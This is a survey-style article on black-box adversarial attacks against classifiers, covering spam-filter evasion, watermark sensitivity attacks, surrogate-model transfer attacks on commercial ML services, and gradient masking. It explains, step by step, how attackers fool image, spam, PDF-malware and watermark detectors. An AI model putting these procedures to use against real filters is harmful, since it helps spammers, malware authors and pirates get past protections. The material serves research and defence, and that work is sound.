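# Transfer-based, score-based and decision-based black-box adversarial attacks

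## What an attacker can see of a classifier

A black-box adversarial attack is a way to make a machine-learning classifier err without access to its internals. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as photographs to kinds of object or files to malware and harmless software. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, whose outputs depend on many numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can calculate how to alter an input so that the output changes. Customers of a commercial image-recognition service upload a picture and receive an answer, but do not have access to the weights.

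Between 2016 and 2018, researchers developed several ways to attack a classifier with only a customer's access, which they sorted into transfer-based, score-based and decision-based attacks. Most of the work concerns images. The classifier under attack is called the target model, and a query is one input sent to it together with the answer it returns.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly visible change to a photograph could make a deep network misclassify it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set they published, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.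 The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and black-box attacks differ mainly in how they find a good direction.

An image is a list $x$ of pixel values between 0 and 1, with a correct class $y$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and submits $x' = x + \delta$, and the classifier assigns it a label $C(x')$. An untargeted attack succeeds if this label is any wrong class, so that $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $C(x') = t$, where $t$ is a class that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on $t$, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

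"Wrong" has two slightly different definitions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) compares the new label with the one the model gave the original image, whereas *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, compares it with the true class. The definitions agree whenever the model classified the original image correctly, and evaluations normally attack only such images.

The perturbation must also be small, and "small" needs a measure. Two are standard:

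$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. If every pixel in a 100 by 100 greyscale image shifts by one grey level out of 255, the L-infinity size of the change is 1/255, about 0.004, and the L2 size is 100/255, about 0.39. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, the size is 1 in both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore about 2.5 times larger than the first in L2 and 255 times larger in L-infinity. A result in one norm does not carry over to the other, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly.

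### The same change at every level of access

The last layer of a classifying network computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

People treat these as probabilities, and the label is simply the class with the largest one.

Suppose the 100-by-100 image shows a cat, and the classifier's three logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. We then shift each pixel by one grey level, up or down, whichever favours dog over cat. For simplicity, assume that each such shift of the whole image lowers the cat logit by 0.1, raises the dog logit by 0.1 and leaves the rabbit logit unchanged. This constant response is a mild idealization, since *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that a linear approximation predicts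 the logits of real networks well when the perturbation is small.

| What the attacker obtains | Original image | After one shift | After six shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 30,000 slopes, one per pixel and class | unchanged | unchanged |
| Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.9, 1.1, 0.0 | 1.4, 1.6, 0.0 |
| Full probability vector | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.625, 0.281, 0.094 | 0.405, 0.495, 0.100 |
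| Top-2 scores | cat 0.665, dog 0.245 | cat 0.625, dog 0.281 | dog 0.495, cat 0.405 |
| Hard label | cat | cat | dog |
| Nothing | – | – | – |

The first shift changes every score but leaves the label at "cat", because the label depends only on which logit is largest. Over the first four shifts, the gap between cat and dog falls from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. At the fifth shift the gap is zero and the image lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top label changes. The sixth shift moves the image across the boundary. An attacker who can see the scores learns after one query that the direction is a good one, while an attacker who can see only the label observes no change in the first five queries.

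An attacker can recover the logits from the full probability vector, except for a constant added to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. For example, the logarithm of the ratio of the cat and dog probabilities, 0.665/0.245, is 1.0, which is the gap between their logits. The top-2 scores also give this gap, but they don't include a score for rabbit. An attacker who wants the label "rabbit" therefore has no number to increase until rabbit enters the top two, so truncated output hinders targeted attacks more than untargeted ones.

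Deployed systems have offered several of these levels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), gives examples from its time. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not sum to one. Google Photos labelled users' pictures without giving scores. An attacker on such services may not even have the list of possible classes, as *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) points out. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition check, which may return only "match" or "no match". Their example for the bottom row is someone who writes malware to get past a victim's filter and cannot query that filter beforehand.

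### The white-box attack

The example took for granted that the attacker knew which way to shift each pixel. White-box access, meaning full knowledge of the target model, makes that easy. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss: a number that is large when the model with weights $\theta$ assigns little probability to the correct class $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which in the example rises from 0.41 for the original image to 0.47 after one shift and 0.90 after six. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a constrained maximization. With a limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation size, it reads:

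$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

An exact solution is usually out of reach for a deep network, so practical attacks approximate one. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

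The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. A single backward pass computes all these rates. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative and discards its size. Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel can move by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so if the loss were exactly linear, the attacker would do best to move every pixel the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid pixel range. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target class $t$ and subtracts the step to lower that loss. The shift in the cat example uses this method with $\epsilon = 1/255$.

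Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear approximation to explain why such faint changes work. If the output's slopes at $n$ pixels have average magnitude $m$, shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output raises it by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the perturbation's L-infinity size stays at $\epsilon$. In the cat example, the gap between cat and dog has a slope of 0.0051 at each pixel. Moving one pixel by one grey level closes the gap by only 0.00002, but moving all 10,000 closes it by 0.2. If the signs are chosen at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The gap then typically changes by about 0.002, a hundredth as much, and is as likely to widen as to narrow.

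With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger "maxout" network to 89.4%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change for a photograph, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that it is acceptable for MNIST because the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. On a colour photograph, the method changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a large image network, using $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

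A single gradient step is a crude way to maximize a curved function. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and moves the image back into the permitted region if a step takes it outside. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

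An attacker can also require a wrong label and make the perturbation as small as possible. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013, using the L2 norm. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) treats the two versions separately because fixing the perturbation size yields a success rate, while minimizing it yields a smallest size for each image. The choice depends partly on the attacker's level of access. An attacker who sees only hard labels has no loss values to guide the search while the label is still correct, and both decision-based attacks in the benchmark minimize the perturbation size.

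### Three replacements for the gradient

Without the target model's weights, an attacker cannot compute $\nabla_x L$ and so cannot use the formula for $x'$ as it stands. Each class of black-box attack compensates for the missing gradient differently.

A transfer-based attack computes the gradient on a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and can differentiate, and submits the resulting image to the target model, hoping that both models misclassify it. A score-based attack sends the target model slightly different versions of the image and uses the changes in the scores to estimate the gradient, or at least to decide which edits to keep. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted labels. It typically starts from an image that the target model already puts in a wrong class and moves it toward the original while the label stays wrong.

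In the cat example, suppose the signs of a surrogate's gradient agree with the target's at 60% of the pixels. Each shift then closes the gap by 0.04 instead of 0.2, so the image reaches the boundary after 25 grey levels instead of five. That change is visible, but each shift still closes the gap by twenty times as much as random signs typically would, and the attacker has sent no queries. An attacker with scores could brighten one pixel at a time and measure the effect. This takes about 10,000 queries for one full gradient and requires a service that reports probabilities to at least six decimal places. An attacker with only labels could start from a photograph of a dog and blend in the cat until the label flips. This locates one point on the decision boundary but doesn't show which way along the boundary the cat lies.

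"Score-based" and "decision-based" describe what the target model returns, while "transfer-based" describes a method and doesn't specify whether the attacker sends queries. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes transfer-based attacks as needing no interaction with the target, which is true when the attacker trains the surrogate on data from elsewhere. But an attacker can also make up training images, have the target model label them, and train the surrogate on those labels. This attack is transfer-based in its method and decision-based in what it gets from the target. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which gave the decision-based class its name, counts it as a variant of transfer attack, while *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) classifies all transfer-based attacks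 as decision-based.

Whether an attack counts as white-box depends on which model the attacker uses to compute the gradient. Dong and colleagues list the fast gradient sign method as both "white" and "transfer"; the formula is the same, but the gradient comes from a different model. Other attacks combine methods, for example by computing a starting image on a surrogate and then refining it with queries to the target. Suya and colleagues call these hybrid attacks. They classify an attacker's access by whether queries are possible, what each query returns and what data the attacker starts with, and they treat the method of attack separately.

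## Query and transfer attacks before 2016

Researchers were evading classifiers using only queries well before anyone tried it on a deep network. They mainly targeted spam filters and watermark detectors, which return one of two answers, so these attacks would later be called decision-based. Attacks that compute a gradient on a surrogate model followed in 2013.

### Getting past a linear spam filter

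Early work on evading spam filters assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send any further message to a test account to see whether it arrives. They call this a membership query. The attacker also has an ideal message $x^a$, the one with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

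$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the cost of changing it by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would have a higher cost than removing most other words. The attacker wants a message that passes the filter at close to the lowest possible cost. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features $n$ and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages.

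A linear filter blocks a message when the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ exceeds a threshold $T$. If the features are continuous, the attacker can measure the weights from hard labels alone. The attacker changes the $n$ features of a blocked message one by one to match a harmless one. The label flips within $n$ queries, and the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, so it serves as the reference feature. A binary search along this feature brings the input almost onto the decision boundary, and a step of one unit away from the boundary gives a starting point at a known distance. From there, the attacker searches along each remaining feature, taking larger and larger steps until the label flips and then bisecting to locate the boundary. The distance to the boundary is inversely proportional to the feature's weight, so a feature that flips the label after a quarter of a unit has four times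 the weight of the reference feature.

Once the attacker knows the weights, they need to change only one feature of the ideal message, the one with the largest ratio $|w_i|/a_i$, because changing any other feature moves the classifier's score less for the same cost. The attacker finds how far to change it with one more line search. Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting cost is within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum, for any $\epsilon$ the attacker chooses.

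Many spam filters, however, record only whether a word is present, so the attacker has no range of values to bisect. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is then NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. If all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a message that already passes and repeatedly either undoes one of its differences from the ideal message or replaces two of them with a single other change, keeping each edit only if the message still passes. Decision-based attacks on images typically proceed the same way.

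To test this method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters (a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model) on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. They simulated 1,000 attacks for each filter and each list of words the spammer might try.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 English words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
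| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 English words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The short list cut the queries about tenfold but led to more altered words. No result cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum-entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm for easy analysis, and they expected a spammer with domain knowledge to need far fewer queries.

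### Evasion without learning the classifier

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), a preprint that became a journal article in 2012, showed that the attacker does not need to reconstruct the filter by measuring every weight. The paper covers any two-class classifier in which one class occupies a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a ball and flag the rest.

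Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker wonders whether any input that costs at most $C$ will pass. Under the cost function above, those inputs form a diamond-shaped region around $x^a$ with $2n$ corners. At each corner the attacker has spent the whole budget on one feature, either raising or lowering it. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means that it also blocks everything between them, so $C$ is too low. If any corner passes, the attacker has an evading input that costs $C$. At most $2n$ queries therefore settle the question for one value of $C$, and a binary search over $C$ does the rest. If the minimum cost lies between known bounds $C^+$ and $C^-$, the search takes

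$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

rounds. An attacker who knows only that the minimum lies between 1 and 1,024, and wants to come within 10% of it, needs seven rounds. With 100 features, that is at most 1,400 queries. A refined version needs on the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,n$ queries, and Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than the larger of $n$ and $L$. Learning the whole boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries, so evasion can be far easier than reconstruction.

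The choice of norm matters a great deal here. If the attacker measures cost by the L2 norm, the corners of the diamond no longer enclose the region in question, and no other set of queries does the job cheaply. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(n-2)/2}$$

queries, which for 100 features and a 10% tolerance is more than $10^{37}$. The L-infinity norm also leads to exponential growth for tolerances below 100%. The prospects are better if the region of inputs that pass is the convex one: a randomized search then works for L2 as well, with queries growing roughly as $n^5$. Attacks on images mostly use L2 or L-infinity, and the regions that a neural network assigns to its classes need not be convex at all, so the polynomial guarantees don't carry over to them. The exponential bound is no protection either, since it concerns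 the worst classifier in the family and not a typical one.

### Watermark detectors as oracles

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in an image or recording, and a detector reports whether the pattern is there. To remove the mark with little damage, an attacker must find a small change that moves the file across the detector's decision boundary, which is the same problem as finding an adversarial example for a two-class classifier. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, pointed out that when the public has access to the detector, an attacker can use it as an oracle that reveals up to one bit about the watermark per experiment. Attackers did use detectors this way. Freedom to Tinker (2006), a technology-policy blog, mentions oracles in analyses of two music-protection schemes, SDMI and MediaMax.

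Cox and Linnartz introduced the sensitivity attack in 1997. Suppose a detector correlates the image with a secret pattern $w$ and reports a watermark when $w \cdot x > T$, which makes it a linear classifier again. The attacker degrades the marked image until the detector no longer finds the mark, then bisects between the two versions to reach a point close to the boundary, where a small change to a single pixel can flip the answer. By testing how much each pixel must change, and in which direction, the attacker estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary (its normal), which for this detector is the secret pattern. Subtracting just enough of that pattern from the marked image removes the mark. In Lowd and Meek's continuous case, the spammer changes a single feature because the total change is measured by adding up absolute changes. Watermark attackers usually want a small squared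 error, which they minimize by spreading the change over all the pixels in proportion to their weights.

Later versions of the sensitivity attack needed fewer operations or fewer assumptions about the detector. The algorithm in *New sensitivity analysis attack* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2005) estimates the watermark in at most $n+1$ operations, where $n$ is the dimension of the signal. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) requires no assumptions about the detection function and uses only the detector's binary output.

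A public contest called BOWS (Break Our Watermarking System) tested such attacks in practice from December 2005. The organisers published three watermarked greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels and an online detector. Entrants had to remove the mark while keeping image quality above 30 decibels, which permits a change of about 8 grey levels in every pixel. Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, found that random noise strong enough to erase the mark left the quality below 20 decibels. His sensitivity attack reached 57 to 61 decibels and changed no pixel by more than 4 grey levels.

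Westfeld's attack took about 100,000 calls to the detector for each image. The organisers had at first allowed 40 requests a day from each internet address, so one image would have taken almost seven years, but they had raised the limit to several thousand by the time he began. The detector also gave inconsistent answers near its boundary. In his first attempt, for 308 of the 4,096 image coefficients he tested, both raising and lowering the coefficient removed the mark. Westfeld attributed this to randomness in the detector's boundary, which other researchers had already proposed as a defence against sensitivity attacks. He avoided the problem by starting from a different point, where large changes to three to five coefficients had already removed the mark.

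*Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information* (Earl, 2007) describes an attack, also developed on BOWS, that follows the boundary instead of estimating its normal, so that it would work even where the boundary is far from flat.

In *SurFree*, a 2021 paper on decision-based attacks, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer claim that the watermarking literature already contained all the ingredients of modern decision-based attacks: binary search to the boundary, estimation of the gradient at a point on it, and a reduction in the number of directions to search. They call HopSkipJump, a label-only attack from 2019, "very similar" to the blind Newton sensitivity attack. The attacker follows a similar procedure and sees similar information in both cases, but the targets are less alike. A watermark detector has two outputs and, in the simplest designs, a flat boundary, while an image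 classifier may have a thousand classes and a curved boundary.

### Surrogates and the first transfer measurements

All these attackers need new queries for every input they want to alter. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) described an attacker who instead queries the target to build a copy of it. This attacker knows which features the target uses and what type of classifier it is, but not its learned parameters or its training data. The attacker gathers similar data from elsewhere, has the target label it, and trains a surrogate on the labeled data. The attacker then uses gradient descent on the surrogate's output to alter a malicious input so that it looks harmless.

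They tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file. The surrogate was trained on only 100 files labeled by the target, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. Even so, the altered files evaded support vector machines and small neural networks with high probability. Once the attacker has the 100 labels, it can alter any number of files without further queries. The method's success depends on how often inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target, which experiments on neural networks soon began to measure.

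In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed the smallest perturbations they could find that made one MNIST network misclassify digits, then tested other networks on the altered digits. To see whether shared training data explained the shared mistakes, they split the training images in half and trained two networks with different architectures on one half and a third network on the other. Examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of only 5% to 8% on networks trained on the other, compared with a little over 2% for random noise of similar size.

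They then enlarged the perturbations from a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. Error rates rose to between 22% and 50% between networks trained on different halves of the data, and to 96% and 98% between the two networks that shared training data. Noise of the same size still caused error rates below 3%. A minimal perturbation moves an image just past one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place, so an attacker who relies on transfer does better with a perturbation larger than the minimum.

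Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014 whether different models also give the same wrong answer, which matters to an attacker who wants a particular label. They took examples that a maxout network misclassified and gave them to two simpler models. A softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its final step, gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose response to an input fades with distance from learned centres, did so only 16.0% of the time, largely because it misclassified fewer of the examples. When only the examples that each model misclassified were counted, the match with the maxout network was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis function network. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the match would be about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their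 view that models trained on the same task learn similar, nearly linear functions, so a direction that misleads one tends to mislead the others.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports transfer between a maxout network and a version trained on both adversarial examples and ordinary images. The original network misclassified most of the adversarial examples computed on it, while the retrained network misclassified 19.6% of them. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the examples computed on the retrained one.

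In all these transfer experiments, the researchers had access to both models. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues applied the method to a remote service, training a surrogate on the labels the service returned.

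## Training a surrogate from a remote service's labels, 2016

In Biggio and colleagues' experiment, the attacker gathered real files for the target to label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, described an attacker who starts with about a hundred images and generates the rest. The target is a deep network on someone else's server, and the attacker uses only the labels it returns. Later versions are titled *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, and *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) credits the paper with the first black-box attack on deep neural networks.

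### From a hundred images to a surrogate

The attacker first collects a small seed set $S_0$ of inputs like those the target handles, such as ten images of each digit. The attacker then chooses an architecture for the surrogate. They don't know the target's architecture, but they know that it takes images and returns one of ten digits, and a standard convolutional network suits that task. The attacker then sends each seed to the target, records the label it returns, and trains the surrogate on the labelled seeds.

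A hundred labelled images make a poor surrogate, and the attacker cannot simply query everything: a 28 by 28 image with 256 grey levels can take $256^{784}$ forms. The fifth step therefore chooses new queries with the help of the surrogate itself. Papernot and colleagues call it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ of the surrogate $F$ is a table of slopes, one for each class and pixel, giving the rate at which that class's output changes as the pixel brightens. The attacker takes the row for the label $C(x)$ that the target gave the image, keeps only the signs, and shifts every pixel by a step $\lambda$:

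$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\,x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}(J_F(x)[C(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\,\}.$$

Here $\rho$ counts the rounds, and $\lambda$ was 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. Suppose the target has labelled an image "3". The attacker uses the surrogate to find how each pixel affects the output for 3, shifts all 784 pixels accordingly, and sends the new image to the target. If the target labels it "8", its decision boundary lies between the two images, and the surrogate can learn this from the new label. The attacker retrains the surrogate from scratch on the enlarged set and repeats the process.

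The surrogate's output changes fastest in this direction, so Papernot and colleagues expected labels there to be the most informative. They wanted the surrogate's boundaries to lie close to the target's and did not need the surrogate to read digits well. The sign in the formula is slightly puzzling because, read literally, it raises the surrogate's output for the label the image already has, which would usually push the image deeper into its class. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, who re-ran the method in *PRADA* (2018), describe the same step as the fast gradient sign method applied to the surrogate's loss, which pushes the image out of its class.

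After training the surrogate, the attacker can run any white-box attack on it. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, then submitted the altered images to the target.

### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the training set, and the attacker queries the service only for labels on the new half. An attacker who starts with $n$ seeds has therefore sent $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

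In a companion paper, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a random sample of fixed size in one pass through a list. The set doubles as before for the first $\sigma$ rounds. After that, the attacker picks $\kappa$ images at random in each round and augments only those. The total becomes

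$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa\,(\rho - \sigma).$$

With 100 seeds, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, and ten rounds take 3,600 instead of 102,400.

They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every three rounds so the augmentation explores both directions. After nine rounds on MNIST, with one deep network imitating another, this raised the share of test images on which the two agreed from 78.01% to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.90%, which was still higher than with the original method and took a small fraction of the queries.

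These totals are small compared with the number of queries needed to recover a network's exact weights. Tramèr and colleagues had used 108,200 queries to do that for a network with 2,225 parameters, whereas Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters. Their surrogates weren't guaranteed to be accurate, but an attacker who only wants wrong labels doesn't need that guarantee. Nelson and colleagues had found much the same for convex classifiers.

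### The MetaMind and traffic-sign tests

MetaMind was a startup that trained image classifiers for customers and hosted them online. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the 50,000 MNIST training images, and about 36 hours later they got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They had supplied the training data, but MetaMind told them nothing about the classifier's architecture or weights. The service returned probabilities, but they kept only the label with the highest probability.

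Papernot et al. ran the attack with two seed sets. One had 150 images from the MNIST test set, 100 for training the surrogate and 50 for checking it. The other had 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates classified 81.20% and 67.00% of the MNIST test images correctly. With a perturbation of 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those computed on the second.

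A surrogate evidently didn't need to be accurate for its adversarial examples to transfer. In the paper's first version, the trackpad surrogate had trained for fewer rounds and was only 47.34% accurate, yet the reported transfer rate was 83.08%. However, only 54.04% of the test images yielded an example that fooled this surrogate, compared with 85.04% for the other one. The wording suggests that the transfer rates cover only those examples. If so, the attacker with trackpad digits obtained a wrong label for about 45% of the images, not 83%.

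The attack also needed a large perturbation to achieve a high transfer rate. For the surrogate trained from MNIST images, the rate was 14.86% at a perturbation of 0.1, 50.28% at 0.2 and 73.67% at 0.25. A perturbation of 0.3 shifts pixels by almost a third of the brightness range, though Papernot and colleagues describe the change as hard for people to notice. The attacker also had little control over the wrong label. As the perturbation grew, MetaMind's outputs converged on 4 and 8, and at 0.25 it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s.

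For the traffic-sign test, the researchers trained the target on their own machine to recognize 43 kinds of sign in 32-by-32 colour images. They used 1,000 seeds for some surrogates and 500 for another, again with six rounds of augmentation, which by the formula comes to 64,000 and 32,000 queries respectively. Transfer rates at a perturbation of 0.3 were between 64% and 69%.

To investigate why adversarial examples transfer from such rough copies, Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs of their MNIST surrogates' loss gradients were independent of those of a target. Two models whose gradients had the same sign at every pixel would give the same fast-gradient-sign perturbation. The test statistic ranged from 61,403 to 88,813, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and agreement rose as the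 surrogate was trained for more rounds.

### Other kinds of model, and the Amazon and Google tests

In the MetaMind attack, the surrogate and the target were both deep networks. In the companion paper, the same group measured transfer on MNIST among five types of model: deep networks, logistic regression (another name for the softmax classifier), linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A decision tree applies a series of tests to individual pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training image.

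In the first experiment, five models of each family were trained on separate sets of 10,000 images, and each model's adversarial examples were tested on the other four in its family. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of one another's examples, and deep networks misclassified at least 49%. The other three families were more resistant.

They then trained one model from each of the five families on all 50,000 training images and tested transfer between families. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on the logistic regression model, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest target, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on where the examples came from. A majority vote of all five models gave limited protection, misclassifying 44.14% of the logistic regression examples. Not all these rates are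 comparable, because the decision-tree attack altered images by only 1.05% on average, while the others altered them by about 11.5%.

An attacker must also be able to train the surrogate from labels alone. With both refinements, a deep-network surrogate matched 77% to 83% of the labels from four of the families, but only 48.62% of those from the decision tree. A support vector machine could imitate another support vector machine but agreed with the deep network and the logistic regression model only 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Papernot and colleagues therefore used deep networks and logistic regression as surrogates when they attacked models on Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API.

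Both services automatically trained a classifier on data the customer uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST again and obtained models with about 92% accuracy. They started from 100 test images and used a perturbation of 0.3. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered images that each target misclassified.

| Rounds | Queries | Amazon, deep-network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, deep-network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
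|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 6, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The paper's headline figures, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from the logistic surrogates after 800 queries. Amazon's documentation later showed that its service used logistic regression, which partly explains the result, since adversarial examples transfer between logistic regression models at a higher rate than within any other model family. Google had not disclosed its method. Ilyas and colleagues caution that the Google service tested here, the Prediction API, is not Cloud Vision, the labelling service they attacked in 2018. The Prediction API hosted models that customers ordered, while Cloud Vision came already trained.

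### Models that hide their gradients

The surrogate attack also exposed a weakness in some defences. Papernot and colleagues use the term gradient masking for methods that leave a model without useful gradients but don't remove its adversarial examples. One defence they tested, defensive distillation, retrains a network on an earlier network's output probabilities. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it directly on a distilled network, but succeeded when they computed it on an ordinary surrogate trained on the distilled network's labels.

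They found a similar reversal with adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data. When the target was trained on perturbations of 0.15 and attacked with perturbations of 0.3, the white-box attack fooled it on 10.12% of images and the surrogate attack on 38.54%, so this single-step method worked better without the target's gradients. Training on perturbations of 0.3 cut the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.31%. They could not run adversarial training properly on Google's service, so they added a large batch of adversarial examples to its training data instead. After six rounds, a new surrogate still produced examples that the retrained model misclassified every time.

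Many researchers later used the attack to test their own defences, according to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018). Against thermometer encoding, a defence that changes how the network represents pixel values, the attack succeeded on only 69% of images, even with a perturbation of 64/255 that made them unrecognizable. The 2018 paper's own surrogate method reached 100%. A defence that withstands the 2016 attack may therefore still fail against a better surrogate.

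### The problem of larger images

None of the 2016 targets classified images larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, take far larger inputs. Inception-v3, a widely used one, has 268,203 input values, compared with 784 for MNIST. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported in *ZOO* that surrogate training "cannot easily scale to ImageNet". The attacker would need a surrogate with enough capacity to imitate Inception-v3 and an enormous number of generated images to train it. Even ten seeds per class and six rounds would take 640,000 queries.

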